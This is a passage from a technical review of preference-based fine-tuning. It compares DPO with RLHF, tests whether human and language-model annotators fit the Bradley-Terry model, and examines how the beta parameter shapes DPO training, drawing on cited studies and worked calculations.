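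The outcome reverses if the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. Suppose the reward model must give C the average of A's and B's scores, while the policy can take any form. The reward model learns the same score for all three responses, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. The DPO policy produces A and B half the time each and almost never produces C.

Online DPO, which collects new labels during training on pairs sampled from the current policy, only partly solves this problem. Shi and colleagues found a case in which a restricted policy trained with online DPO still did worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make the two methods' updates similar. But if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, and neither can express the true one, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well and online DPO can beat both. Fresh samples give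 more weight to the responses the policy now produces, which reward learning on a fixed dataset can't do.

If neither the reward model nor the policy can express the truth and their restrictions differ, which method does better depends partly on luck. In one construction, the reward model can express only one set of scores, which wrongly ranks C above B. RLHF still beats DPO, 0.729 to 0.667, because those scores happen to move the policy away from C.

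Shi and colleagues tested the main predictions on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. Online DPO did better when RLHF used a weak reward model, whether or not the policy was restricted.

### Why a policy can be harder to specify than a reward

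These cases treat the two restrictions alike, but Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose one token at a time, and the optimal choice depends on how the response might continue:

opt(next token) ∝ ref(next token) · exp(q/β), where q = β · log(average of exp(r/β)).

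The average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response after that token.

Suppose that each response consists of an opening and an ending, and that the reward is 1 for a correct ending and 0 otherwise. The reference model ends correctly 50% of the time after opening X, but only 10% of the time after opening Y. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of X to Y by

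(0.5 · e + 0.5) / (0.1 · e + 0.9) ≈ 1.6.

A reward model only has to identify a correct ending, but the policy also has to compute, when it generates the opening, how likely the reference model is to end correctly from there.

The same difference can make DPO need more data, even if the policy can express the optimum. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses where only k of the d features of the first token affect its reward directly. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but the policy can't, because the value of the first token also depends on what may follow, and that dependence can involve all d features. With n comparisons, the average squared error in the reward gaps is at most of order √(k · log d / n) for the reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO.

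With 10 relevant features out of 10,000 and 10,000 comparisons, these expressions are about 0.1 and 1, leaving out constants. They become equal at about 1.1 million comparisons, and beyond that the theorem no longer shows an advantage for RLHF. The reward model also needs a training method that favours sparse solutions, and ordinary reward modelling doesn't use one. Still, in tests with GPT-2 and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

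### How well implicit rewards generalise

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two kinds of reward on larger models. They trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same preference data, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested how often each scored the preferred response higher in new pairs. On held-out data from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, practically a tie. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and using the implicit reward lowered accuracy by 3% on average and 7% at most.

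The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues gave a DPO-trained model two more rounds of DPO on its own responses, labelled either by its implicit reward or by a separate reward model. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 11.1% with the implicit reward and to 13.9% with the separate reward model.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their dependence on the wording of responses. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the language model's internal representation of the whole response. Training it on one pair raises the reward of any response whose representation is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens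 must sum to 1. Making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer can therefore make "Certainly" less likely, even though they mean the same thing.

They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. In the training data, every chosen response expressed agreement and every rejected one expressed disagreement. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked these original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, explicit reward models were still right every time, but implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so training had made the implicit rewards favour disagreement when the wording was new.

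The effect was smaller on ordinary datasets and sometimes reversed. The table gives average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
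| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar, and as well or better when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues don't explain the second result. They also found a gap of more than ten points on held-out chat data, where Lin and colleagues found almost none, so the size of the disadvantage seems to depend on the models and training settings. Accuracy at ranking given texts only indirectly measures how good a policy's own responses are.

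### Generation and verification

If the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, RLHF should have no advantage over DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this equivalence in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, then asked why RLHF still tends to do better. The extra samples RLHF trains on contain no new human judgements, since the reward model that labels them learned from the same preference data.

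One experiment compared offline and online DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using the same starting model, data and optimiser. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a learned reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Labelling nearly three times as many prompts barely improved the online version, so the number of samples didn't explain its advantage.

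Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn the reward from fewer examples than it would need to learn the optimal policy directly. Reinforcement learning then turns the simple reward into a policy, so RLHF in effect searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one as large as the policy.

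If this account is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is as simple as judging. For two-word summaries, the online version gained only about 1 percentage point. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, so that judging accurately would require knowing the reference text. But a simpler explanation for the ROUGE-L result may be that the reward model scored summaries inaccurately because it had to guess a reference it couldn't see.

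Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. They proved that the implicit reward can be higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones without the policy learning to produce the correct ones. With β at 0.1, making the reward 1 higher for correct responses requires raising their probability by a factor of at most e^10, about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the new policy may still solve it only once in 45 million.

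Razin and colleagues confirmed this on a puzzle that asks for a route through a network visiting every point exactly once and returning to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet the policy never produced a correct route. The difficulty of generation therefore can't explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. They acknowledge that it may still explain why DPO produces worse policies than RLHF, because a policy that ranks good responses highly is useful only if it can also generate them.

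### Large networks and poor reward models

On the training pairs, the projection argument is weaker for a modern network than for a policy with one parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model has more than 10,000 parameters for each response in the UltraFeedback data, so it can probably fit every comparison there at once. The comparison counts would then matter much less. But many different policies fit the training pairs equally well, and the experiments on paraphrases show that a trained policy can still rank new responses badly.

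Making a model larger also doesn't guarantee that it can express the optimum for every response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that for some language models and some simple pass-or-fail checks, no model that writes one token at a time can match the original model's distribution restricted to responses that pass. Such targets may be rare in practice. A network can probably express the optimum much more easily when the preference is for politer answers than when it is for correct solutions to hard puzzles.

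The more practical reply is that RLHF depends on a good reward model, which developers may not have. Shi and colleagues point to an early OpenAI system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. In the three-response example, a reward model limited to scores of the form (s, −s, 0) would learn s = 1 from comparisons of A with C. RLHF would then produce the same policy as DPO, with the same fall in expected reward. Shi and colleagues also suggest that a weak reward model explains why DPO beat reinforcement learning in an experiment in the original DPO paper.

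## Do real annotators choose as Bradley-Terry says?

Experiments can test assumption (a), that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers have measured how often people agree with each other and with themselves, and how often language models contradict themselves when they act as annotators. Very few have tested the model's rule that odds multiply, and most of the evidence on it comes from gambles, jokes or moral dilemmas, not from people comparing responses to a prompt.

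### Cycles in one person's choices

Amos Tversky started the dispute in psychology with *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people pairs drawn from five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble had slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each participant saw every pair 20 times. Several chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, whose odds looked nearly the same, but chose the better odds between the first gamble and the last, so their preferences formed a systematic cycle. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, so his experiment showed that such cycles exist but didn't establish how common they are.

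Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober replied in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that most such data don't require inconsistent people. Someone may have a consistent order of preference at every moment but switch between orders from one choice to the next. A single order can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so any mixture of orders satisfies

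P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

A cycle in which each probability is 2/3 is exactly at this limit, and one in which each is 70% exceeds it. Regenwetter and his co-authors found that most of the data fit preference orders that vary but are each consistent.

Bradley-Terry imposes a much stricter condition than either side's test. Suppose someone prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The table shows how often they may prefer A to C under each condition.

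| Condition | Permitted preference for A over C |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 84.5% exactly |
| Strong stochastic transitivity, which holds for fixed scores with independent, identical noise | 70% to 100% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity, which Tversky's participants violated | 50% to 100% |
| Any mixture of consistent orders | 40% to 100% |

The 2011 reply therefore defends people's consistency but not Bradley-Terry. A person who switches between preference orders can produce the same misfit as a group of people who disagree.

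### How often human annotators agree

Agreement rates alone can't test the Bradley-Terry model, because it can fit any rate with some gap in scores, but they do show how noisy the labels are. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method of generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, above the 60% to 75% range it gives for comparison. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, people relabelled pairs that already had verified human labels. Without language models, they matched the earlier labels 81% of the time in one group of tasks and 76% in another. With a language model's help and retrieved examples, the figures rose to 93% and 84%, which suggests that some disagreement came from missing information.

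MT-Bench, a set of test conversations with six models, has several human votes for some pairs of responses. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, count 1,132 unanimous pairs out of 1,814, or 62%. This figure overstates the consensus because many of the "unanimous" pairs have a single vote. The benchmark has about 3,300 human votes, an average of fewer than two per pair.

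The same person may also choose differently when shown the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

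If someone picks their favourite with probability p each time, independently, two choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

A repeat rate of 68% corresponds to p = 80%, and the rates for "much better" and "slightly better" correspond to p of about 85% and 71%. Stronger preferences were repeated more often, as Bradley-Terry and every other model with noisy scores predict. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" presumably counted as a mismatch, so the true figures could be quite different.

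The repeat rate of 68% is no higher than the 68% to 72% agreement between different people in the early RLHF projects. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but much of what looks like disagreement between people may be inconsistency within each person. That would favour Bradley-Terry, which handles random error around shared scores much better than it handles opposing tastes.

Averages over many people can be stable even when individual labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about where advertisements appear in model responses, repeatedly split the data into random halves, and estimated the preferences in each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. But this stability isn't evidence for Bradley-Terry, since a preference cycle in the population would also appear in both halves.

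### Why annotators disagree

Different causes of disagreement have different consequences for the model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to separate several of these causes.

Some annotators have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. In a 1964 study of political surveys, Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same question at different times. When such annotators choose at random, their labels are mixed with everyone else's, and the pooled preferences may not fit Bradley-Terry. In the earlier example, pooling careful and careless annotators gave preferences of 70%, 70% and 74%, which no set of scores fits.

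Other annotators form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so the wording of the question or the order of the responses can change their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a model with random noise can describe these annotators reasonably well. If an annotator would choose A in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference for A is defensible, as long as the variation reflects relevant considerations and not which response came first.

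Annotators can also interpret the instructions differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator may be consistent, so asking the same person twice wouldn't reveal the problem. Their pooled labels mix several sets of scores, and a single set generally can't represent that mixture.

These causes affect the results in practice. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So the inconsistency didn't simply average out. But these annotators rated single items, so we can't tell from this result how far paired comparisons depart from Bradley-Terry.

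### Lost detail and irreconcilable preferences

A reward model can fit human comparisons poorly because of the preferences themselves or because of its network. The model scores a numerical representation of each text, called an embedding, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues use this to split the loss into two parts.

For a pair of responses, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first. Let b be the average of p over all pairs that have the same two embeddings, so that b is a blurred version of the true preference. Let f be the probability that the fitted scores predict. Then

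excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ b) + average of KL(b ‖ f).

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the detail that the embedding discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how poorly the scores fit the preferences that the embedding preserves. If every response has its own embedding, b equals p and the first term is zero. If all responses share one embedding, b is 50% for every pair, and equal scores make the second term zero.

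Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the 2/3 cycle. They describe three responses by two binary features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. Every blurred preference is then 50%, so the embedding loss is 0.038 and the agreement cost is zero. An embedding that keeps both features distinguishes all three responses and reveals the cycle, so the embedding loss falls to zero and the agreement cost rises to 0.038.

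They also prove a lower bound for scores whose predictions are no more extreme than the blurred preferences:

excess loss ≥ 2 · (average of (p − b)²) + (ℓ² / 2) · W, where ℓ = log[(1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)].

W is the weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least 50% + δ. Triples that contain a very one-sided preference get less weight. For the 2/3 cycle with all three responses distinguishable, δ is 1/6 and the bound is 0.012, about a third of the actual loss. Dong and colleagues extend the result to DPO by replacing the score with the implicit reward. Their version multiplies the first term by 8, but the bound does not hold in general with a coefficient above 2.

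Dong and colleagues tested the split on three sets of human data: Jester, which contains ratings of jokes that they turned into comparisons; Sushi, which contains rankings of types of sushi; and MT-Bench, which contains judgements of chatbot responses. They embedded each joke, sushi type or response with a pretrained text encoder and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased.

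These results show that real pooled preferences contain conflicts that one set of scores can't resolve. On Jester and Sushi, the conflicts can come only from pooling, because a person who rates or ranks every item can't produce a cycle alone. MT-Bench is closer to DPO's setting, but it has so few votes per pair that chance can create apparent conflicts. Dong and colleagues also present the results only as curves and don't state how much agreement is lost.

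The evidence doesn't support their further conclusion that embeddings trade off detail against consistency, which they base on the total loss often being lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. If a more detailed embedding keeps all the old distinctions, the old scores can still be used, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. In the 2/3 cycle, the total is 0.038 with either embedding. A higher total must therefore come from how they fitted the scores. In the DPO tests, for instance, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group of responses, so they never fitted the scores to the finer embedding.

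Dong and colleagues also studied a process that repeatedly fits a reward, shifts the response distribution towards high rewards and updates the embedding. They proved that neither part of the loss is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and that the process settles only when all responses still in use have the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total loss rose.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted a mixture model to human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The main component, with 59% of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, gave priority to doctors, executives and people obeying the law, and the remaining 15% followed a third order. A single set of scores would average over these moral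 views, although the votes alone can't show whether each component is a separate group of people.

### Language models as annotators

Language models are more consistent annotators than people in some respects. In TaP's sample, pairs of model annotators agreed more than 90% of the time, and models agreed with people up to 90.33% of the time. But models can agree with each other and still differ from people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model predicted users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and models favoured the personalised answer much more often than users did.

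Several researchers have counted preference cycles in model judges' choices. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) uses long answers to factual questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses UltraFeedback.

| Judge | Counted by | Rate of intransitive choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
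| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% |

A judge that flipped a coin would produce a cycle in 25% of all triples, or in 50% of triples whose first two results form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Jahan and colleagues treat other triples as untestable, because if B beats both A and C, the third comparison can't create a cycle. All five judges did better than chance, but they are older models, so the rates may not apply to judges that developers use today.

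Some of these cycles may come from the order in which the judge saw the responses. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with the comparisons A–B, B–C and C–A. A judge that always picked the first response would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. If they presented the pairs this way, a bias towards the first position would inflate the counts. The three judges' cycle rates do rise with their sensitivity to order. Swapping the two answers changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, Llama 4's by 1.7 and Gemini's by 2.0. Tripathi and colleagues varied the order to reduce this problem and still found cycles.

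*ELSPR* (2025) suggests two other causes. Responses may be so similar in quality that the judge can't reliably tell them apart, or each may be best on a different criterion, such as rigour, vividness or detail. The second cause resembles Tversky's gambles, where people switched between comparing prizes and comparing odds. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that cycles can also make the order of models on a leaderboard depend on which model they are all compared against.

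When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, judges comparing pairs changed their preference in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when they scored each response separately. This bias doesn't violate Bradley-Terry, because a judge that likes assertive text can give it a higher score. A different test bears directly on Luce's choice axiom. The judges ranked responses A and B with a third response, and then again with a different third response. The order of A and B reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on where the third response appeared. Some of these reversals may be noise, which repeated trials with the same three responses would have measured.

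Chawla and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a car should sacrifice, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They estimated the choice probabilities for each pair by sampling repeatedly, using four versions of each prompt and showing the items in both orders.

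They first tested whether a single ranking plus noise could explain the choices, by comparing violations of strong stochastic transitivity with those in simulations based on one ranking. The simulations allowed the choice probability to be any increasing function of the score gap. In nearly every case, the models violated the condition more than the simulations did, even with the prompt and presentation order held fixed. The excess, averaged over triples, ranged from 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

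Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orders. It gives each order k a share s(k), a set of scores r(k, i) and a coin-flip rate a(k):

P(i over j) = Σ s(k) · [ a(k)/2 + (1 − a(k)) · σ(r(k, i) − r(k, j)) ].

To guard against over-fitting, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the missing results. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry order, with the largest gains on isotopes and moral dilemmas.

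This is strong evidence that these models' choices don't come from one order plus noise, but weaker evidence that several orders explain the whole misfit. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture put practically all its weight on one order, yet the models still broke strong stochastic transitivity, by as much as 7.7 points for OLMo 3 7B on isotopes. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like separate orders.

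Separate orders also needn't reflect separate values. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two of its orders and forty-first in the main one. City populations have only one correct order, so both ranks are errors. If such a model labels pairs for DPO, the implicit reward averages these errors just as it averages real differences of opinion.

### Why ordinary datasets can't settle the question

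Testing whether odds multiply requires comparing A with B, B with C and A with C, and collecting enough labels on each pair to estimate its choice probability. A typical preference dataset has only two responses per prompt and one label per pair, so it cannot support this test.

Some larger datasets can't show cycles. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences, but more than 95% come from SHP-2, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if its score is higher. Because these labels follow the order of the scores, they can't form a cycle, and neither can comparisons based on average ratings. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the creators of HelpSteer2 first released only the mean scores from five annotators and added individual annotations later.

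There seems to be no published count of cycles in people's preferences between language-model responses. Jahan and colleagues counted cycles only for model judges. MT-Bench has six responses to each of its 160 prompts, or 20 possible triples per prompt, but its votes are too sparse to give reliable probabilities.

Even a count of cycles would prove little, because noisy choices produce cycles under Bradley-Terry too. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 84.5% of the time, which fits the model exactly. Collecting one independent label for each pair then gives a cycle 15% of the time. If they instead prefer A to C 75% of the time, which doesn't fit, the rate is 19%. Without knowing the true preferences, we couldn't tell these cases apart from the cycle rate alone.

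### The cost of a proper test

In the earlier example without a cycle, annotators prefer A to B and B to C 70% of the time each, and A to C 75% of the time. The log-odds around the triangle then sum to S = 0.596 instead of zero. An estimate of log-odds from n independent labels has a variance of about 1/[n · p · (1 − p)]. With n labels for each pair, the variance of S is therefore

(1/n) · [1/0.21 + 1/0.21 + 1/0.1875] ≈ 14.86 / n.

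A two-sided test at 5% significance has 80% power when S is about 2.80 standard errors from zero, so

n ≈ 2.80² · 14.86 / 0.596² ≈ 330.

Testing one triple takes about 330 labels per pair, or nearly 1,000 in total. Detecting a strong violation takes far fewer, about 25 per pair for the 2/3 cycle.

One thousand labels is a modest number for preference data. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour and labelled 15 pairs in about half an hour. At that rate, the labels would cost roughly $500. The obstacle is how datasets are designed, since developers usually prefer to spend their budget on new prompts.

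A single triple is also weak evidence about preferences in general, so a useful study would pool many. How much pooling helps depends on whether researchers can predict the direction of the violation. For example, they might name the shortest response A, the middle one B and the longest C, predict that S will be positive, and then average S over triples. If they can't predict the direction, positive and negative values may cancel, so they have to add up the squares of S instead. The table assumes that every triple has a violation of the same size.

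| Triples | Labels per pair, direction predicted | Labels per pair, direction unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 330 |
| 10 | 33 | 68 |
| 100 | 3 or 4 | 17 |

If a direction is predicted, pooling spreads the same 1,000 labels over more triples. If no direction is predicted, pooling requires fewer labels per pair but more in total, about 2,000 for 10 triples and 5,100 for 100. These figures become rough when each pair has few labels, because the log-odds are infinite if all of a pair's labels agree.

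Researchers can avoid log-odds altogether if they can predict the direction. Under Bradley-Terry,

P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(B over A) · P(C over B) · P(A over C),

so with independent labels a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction. With preferences of 70%, 70% and 75%, one label per pair gives the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" 12.3% of the time and the reverse cycle 6.8% of the time. Detecting this imbalance takes about 480 triples with a single label on each pair, or 1,440 labels in total. Developers could build this into an ordinary dataset by collecting three responses to some prompts and having different annotators compare each pair.

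*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a more general test of whether comparisons fit the model. But no test on pooled labels can distinguish people who disagree with each other from people who switch between rankings. That requires repeated choices from the same person, as in Tversky's experiment, but a person who sees the same two responses many times may remember their earlier answer.

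## How far do the reference policy and beta change the result?

Developers have to pick the reference policy and β because annotators' preferences can't determine either. Researchers disagree even about what increasing β does. In the derivation of DPO, β is the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. But He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *SP2DPO* that larger values give stronger updates and smaller values keep the policy closer to the reference. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, also treats a larger β as stronger pressure on the model.

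*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows how both descriptions can arise. β sets the optimum of the DPO loss, but it also multiplies the gradient, so it affects how fast training approaches that optimum.

### How a small beta can stall training

For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin M has size β · σ(−β · M). M starts at zero, so the first gradient has size β/2. Plain stochastic gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient, so dividing β by ten also divides the first step by ten.

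A smaller β also puts the optimum further away. If annotators prefer a response 80% of the time, the optimal margin is log 4 / β, which is about 14 at β = 0.1 and 1,386 at β = 0.001. At β = 0.001, the margin therefore has to grow a hundred times as much, and the first training steps are a hundredth of the size.

Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair stalls once the gradient falls below some threshold τ, which stands in for noise, a shrinking learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting β · σ(−β · M) equal to τ gives

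1 + e^(β·M) = β/τ, so M = log(β/τ − 1) / β.

The formula applies only if β is more than twice τ. Otherwise the first gradient is at or below the threshold, and the policy stays equal to the reference policy. The table shows the result for τ = 0.0006.

| β | First gradient | Margin at which training stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 424 |
| 0.00275 | 0.0014 | 464 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 275 |
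| 0.1 | 0.05 | 51 |

The margin does not change below 0.0012. Above that, it rises to a peak at about 4.6 times τ and then declines.

To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SGD on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, using 14 values of β and one learning rate. The margins below are averages over held-out pairs, and the last column shows them multiplied by β.

| β | Average margin | KL divergence per token | β × margin |
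|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 122 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.075 | 22 | 0.07 | 1.64 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.01 | 3.69 |

The curve has the predicted shape, but this isn't an independent test because Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep. The largest average margin is 152, below the predicted 464, and the policy still moved noticeably at β = 0.001, inside the supposed dead zone.

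If every run had reached the population optimum, β times the average margin (last column) would be the same in every row, because it would equal the average reward gap. But it rises more than a hundredfold, so the runs with a small β stopped far short of their optimum. To the right of the peak, the policy stays closer to the reference as β grows, as the KL penalty implies. To the left, it stays closer as β shrinks, because slow training outweighs the weaker penalty.

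Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so any constant factor that β applies to every gradient cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2. With AdamW, policies stayed near the reference only when β was about one millionth or less. In ordinary DPO training, then, a smaller β lets the policy move further, as in the derivation.

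### Why losses at different betas are not comparable

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin M only through their product. A margin of 100 with β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 with β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far from the reference.

Kruzhilov found the same effect in real training runs on UltraFeedback. One run used β = 0.01, and the other used β = 0.02 with half the learning rate.

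| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss after six epochs | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |

A developer comparing validation losses would see no difference between these models. In similar pairs of runs on other models and datasets, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 2 to 10, although the loss curves also differed on one noisy dataset.

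Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract log 2 from the loss and divide by β:

(1/β) · log[(1 + e^(−β·M)) / 2].

The minimum stays where it was, but β no longer multiplies the gradient, and runs that move different distances now have different losses. With SGD, the change is equivalent to rescaling the learning rate, so it shouldn't produce better models. In a comparison over eight random seeds, benchmark scores did not differ significantly from those of standard DPO with a matching learning rate.

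### What happens when developers vary beta

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch with AdamW, changing only β. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Before preference training, the model scored 6.8%. The last three methods adjust β during training, so the first column shows their initial β.

| β | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
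|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 22.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 10.5% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 10.8% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.8 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 15.2% |

For standard DPO, the original paper's default of β = 0.1 gives less than half the win rate of β = 0.01. At β = 0.8, training brings no improvement, as expected when the KL penalty is too strong. The best value was the smallest one tried, so a smaller β might have done better. The best value is also close to the effective β of the open recipes described earlier, which is about 0.01 for a 500-token response.

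But β = 0.01 is not a safe default. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs, the policy trained with β = 0.01 moved too far from the reference policy and did worse than the one trained with 0.02. He and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on four instruction-tuned models, and the best value varied by model. For Mistral 7B, the best of the three raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 13.7% to 32.6%. Similar values barely helped Llama-3-8B in Qu and colleagues' test. The starting model, learning rate and length of training all affect which β works.

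Label noise matters too. Suppose the probability of a choice is the logistic function of the true reward gap divided by a noise scale s. Kruzhilov points out that the β in the DPO loss is then the weight of the KL penalty divided by s. Doubling both the weight and s leaves the loss unchanged, so preference data can't separate a stronger penalty from noisier labels. The same β can therefore impose a different penalty on a dataset with more careful annotators.

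Pollanen trained three models with 7 billion parameters at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, looking for abrupt changes in ability. Mistral-7B's average score on logic questions was positive only when β was 0.008, 0.010 or 0.012. A positive score means that the model favoured correct answers. Pollanen calls this a phase transition. Neither of the other two models showed this pattern.

The evidence for a transition is weak. Each run lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step, and the logic score averages only three questions. At β = 0.01, the three scores were −0.62, 2.38 and −1.62, which average close to zero. The positive averages ranged from 0.04 to 0.16, while the standard deviation between random seeds at a nearby β was about 0.13. The model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at β = 0.02, outside the band.

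Pollanen also reports that high values of β do lasting damage. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored lower on logic than models trained for 200 steps at 0.01 alone (−0.12 against 0.29, averaged over five seeds). But the first group trained for twice as many steps, so the extra training could explain the difference. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would have separated the two explanations.

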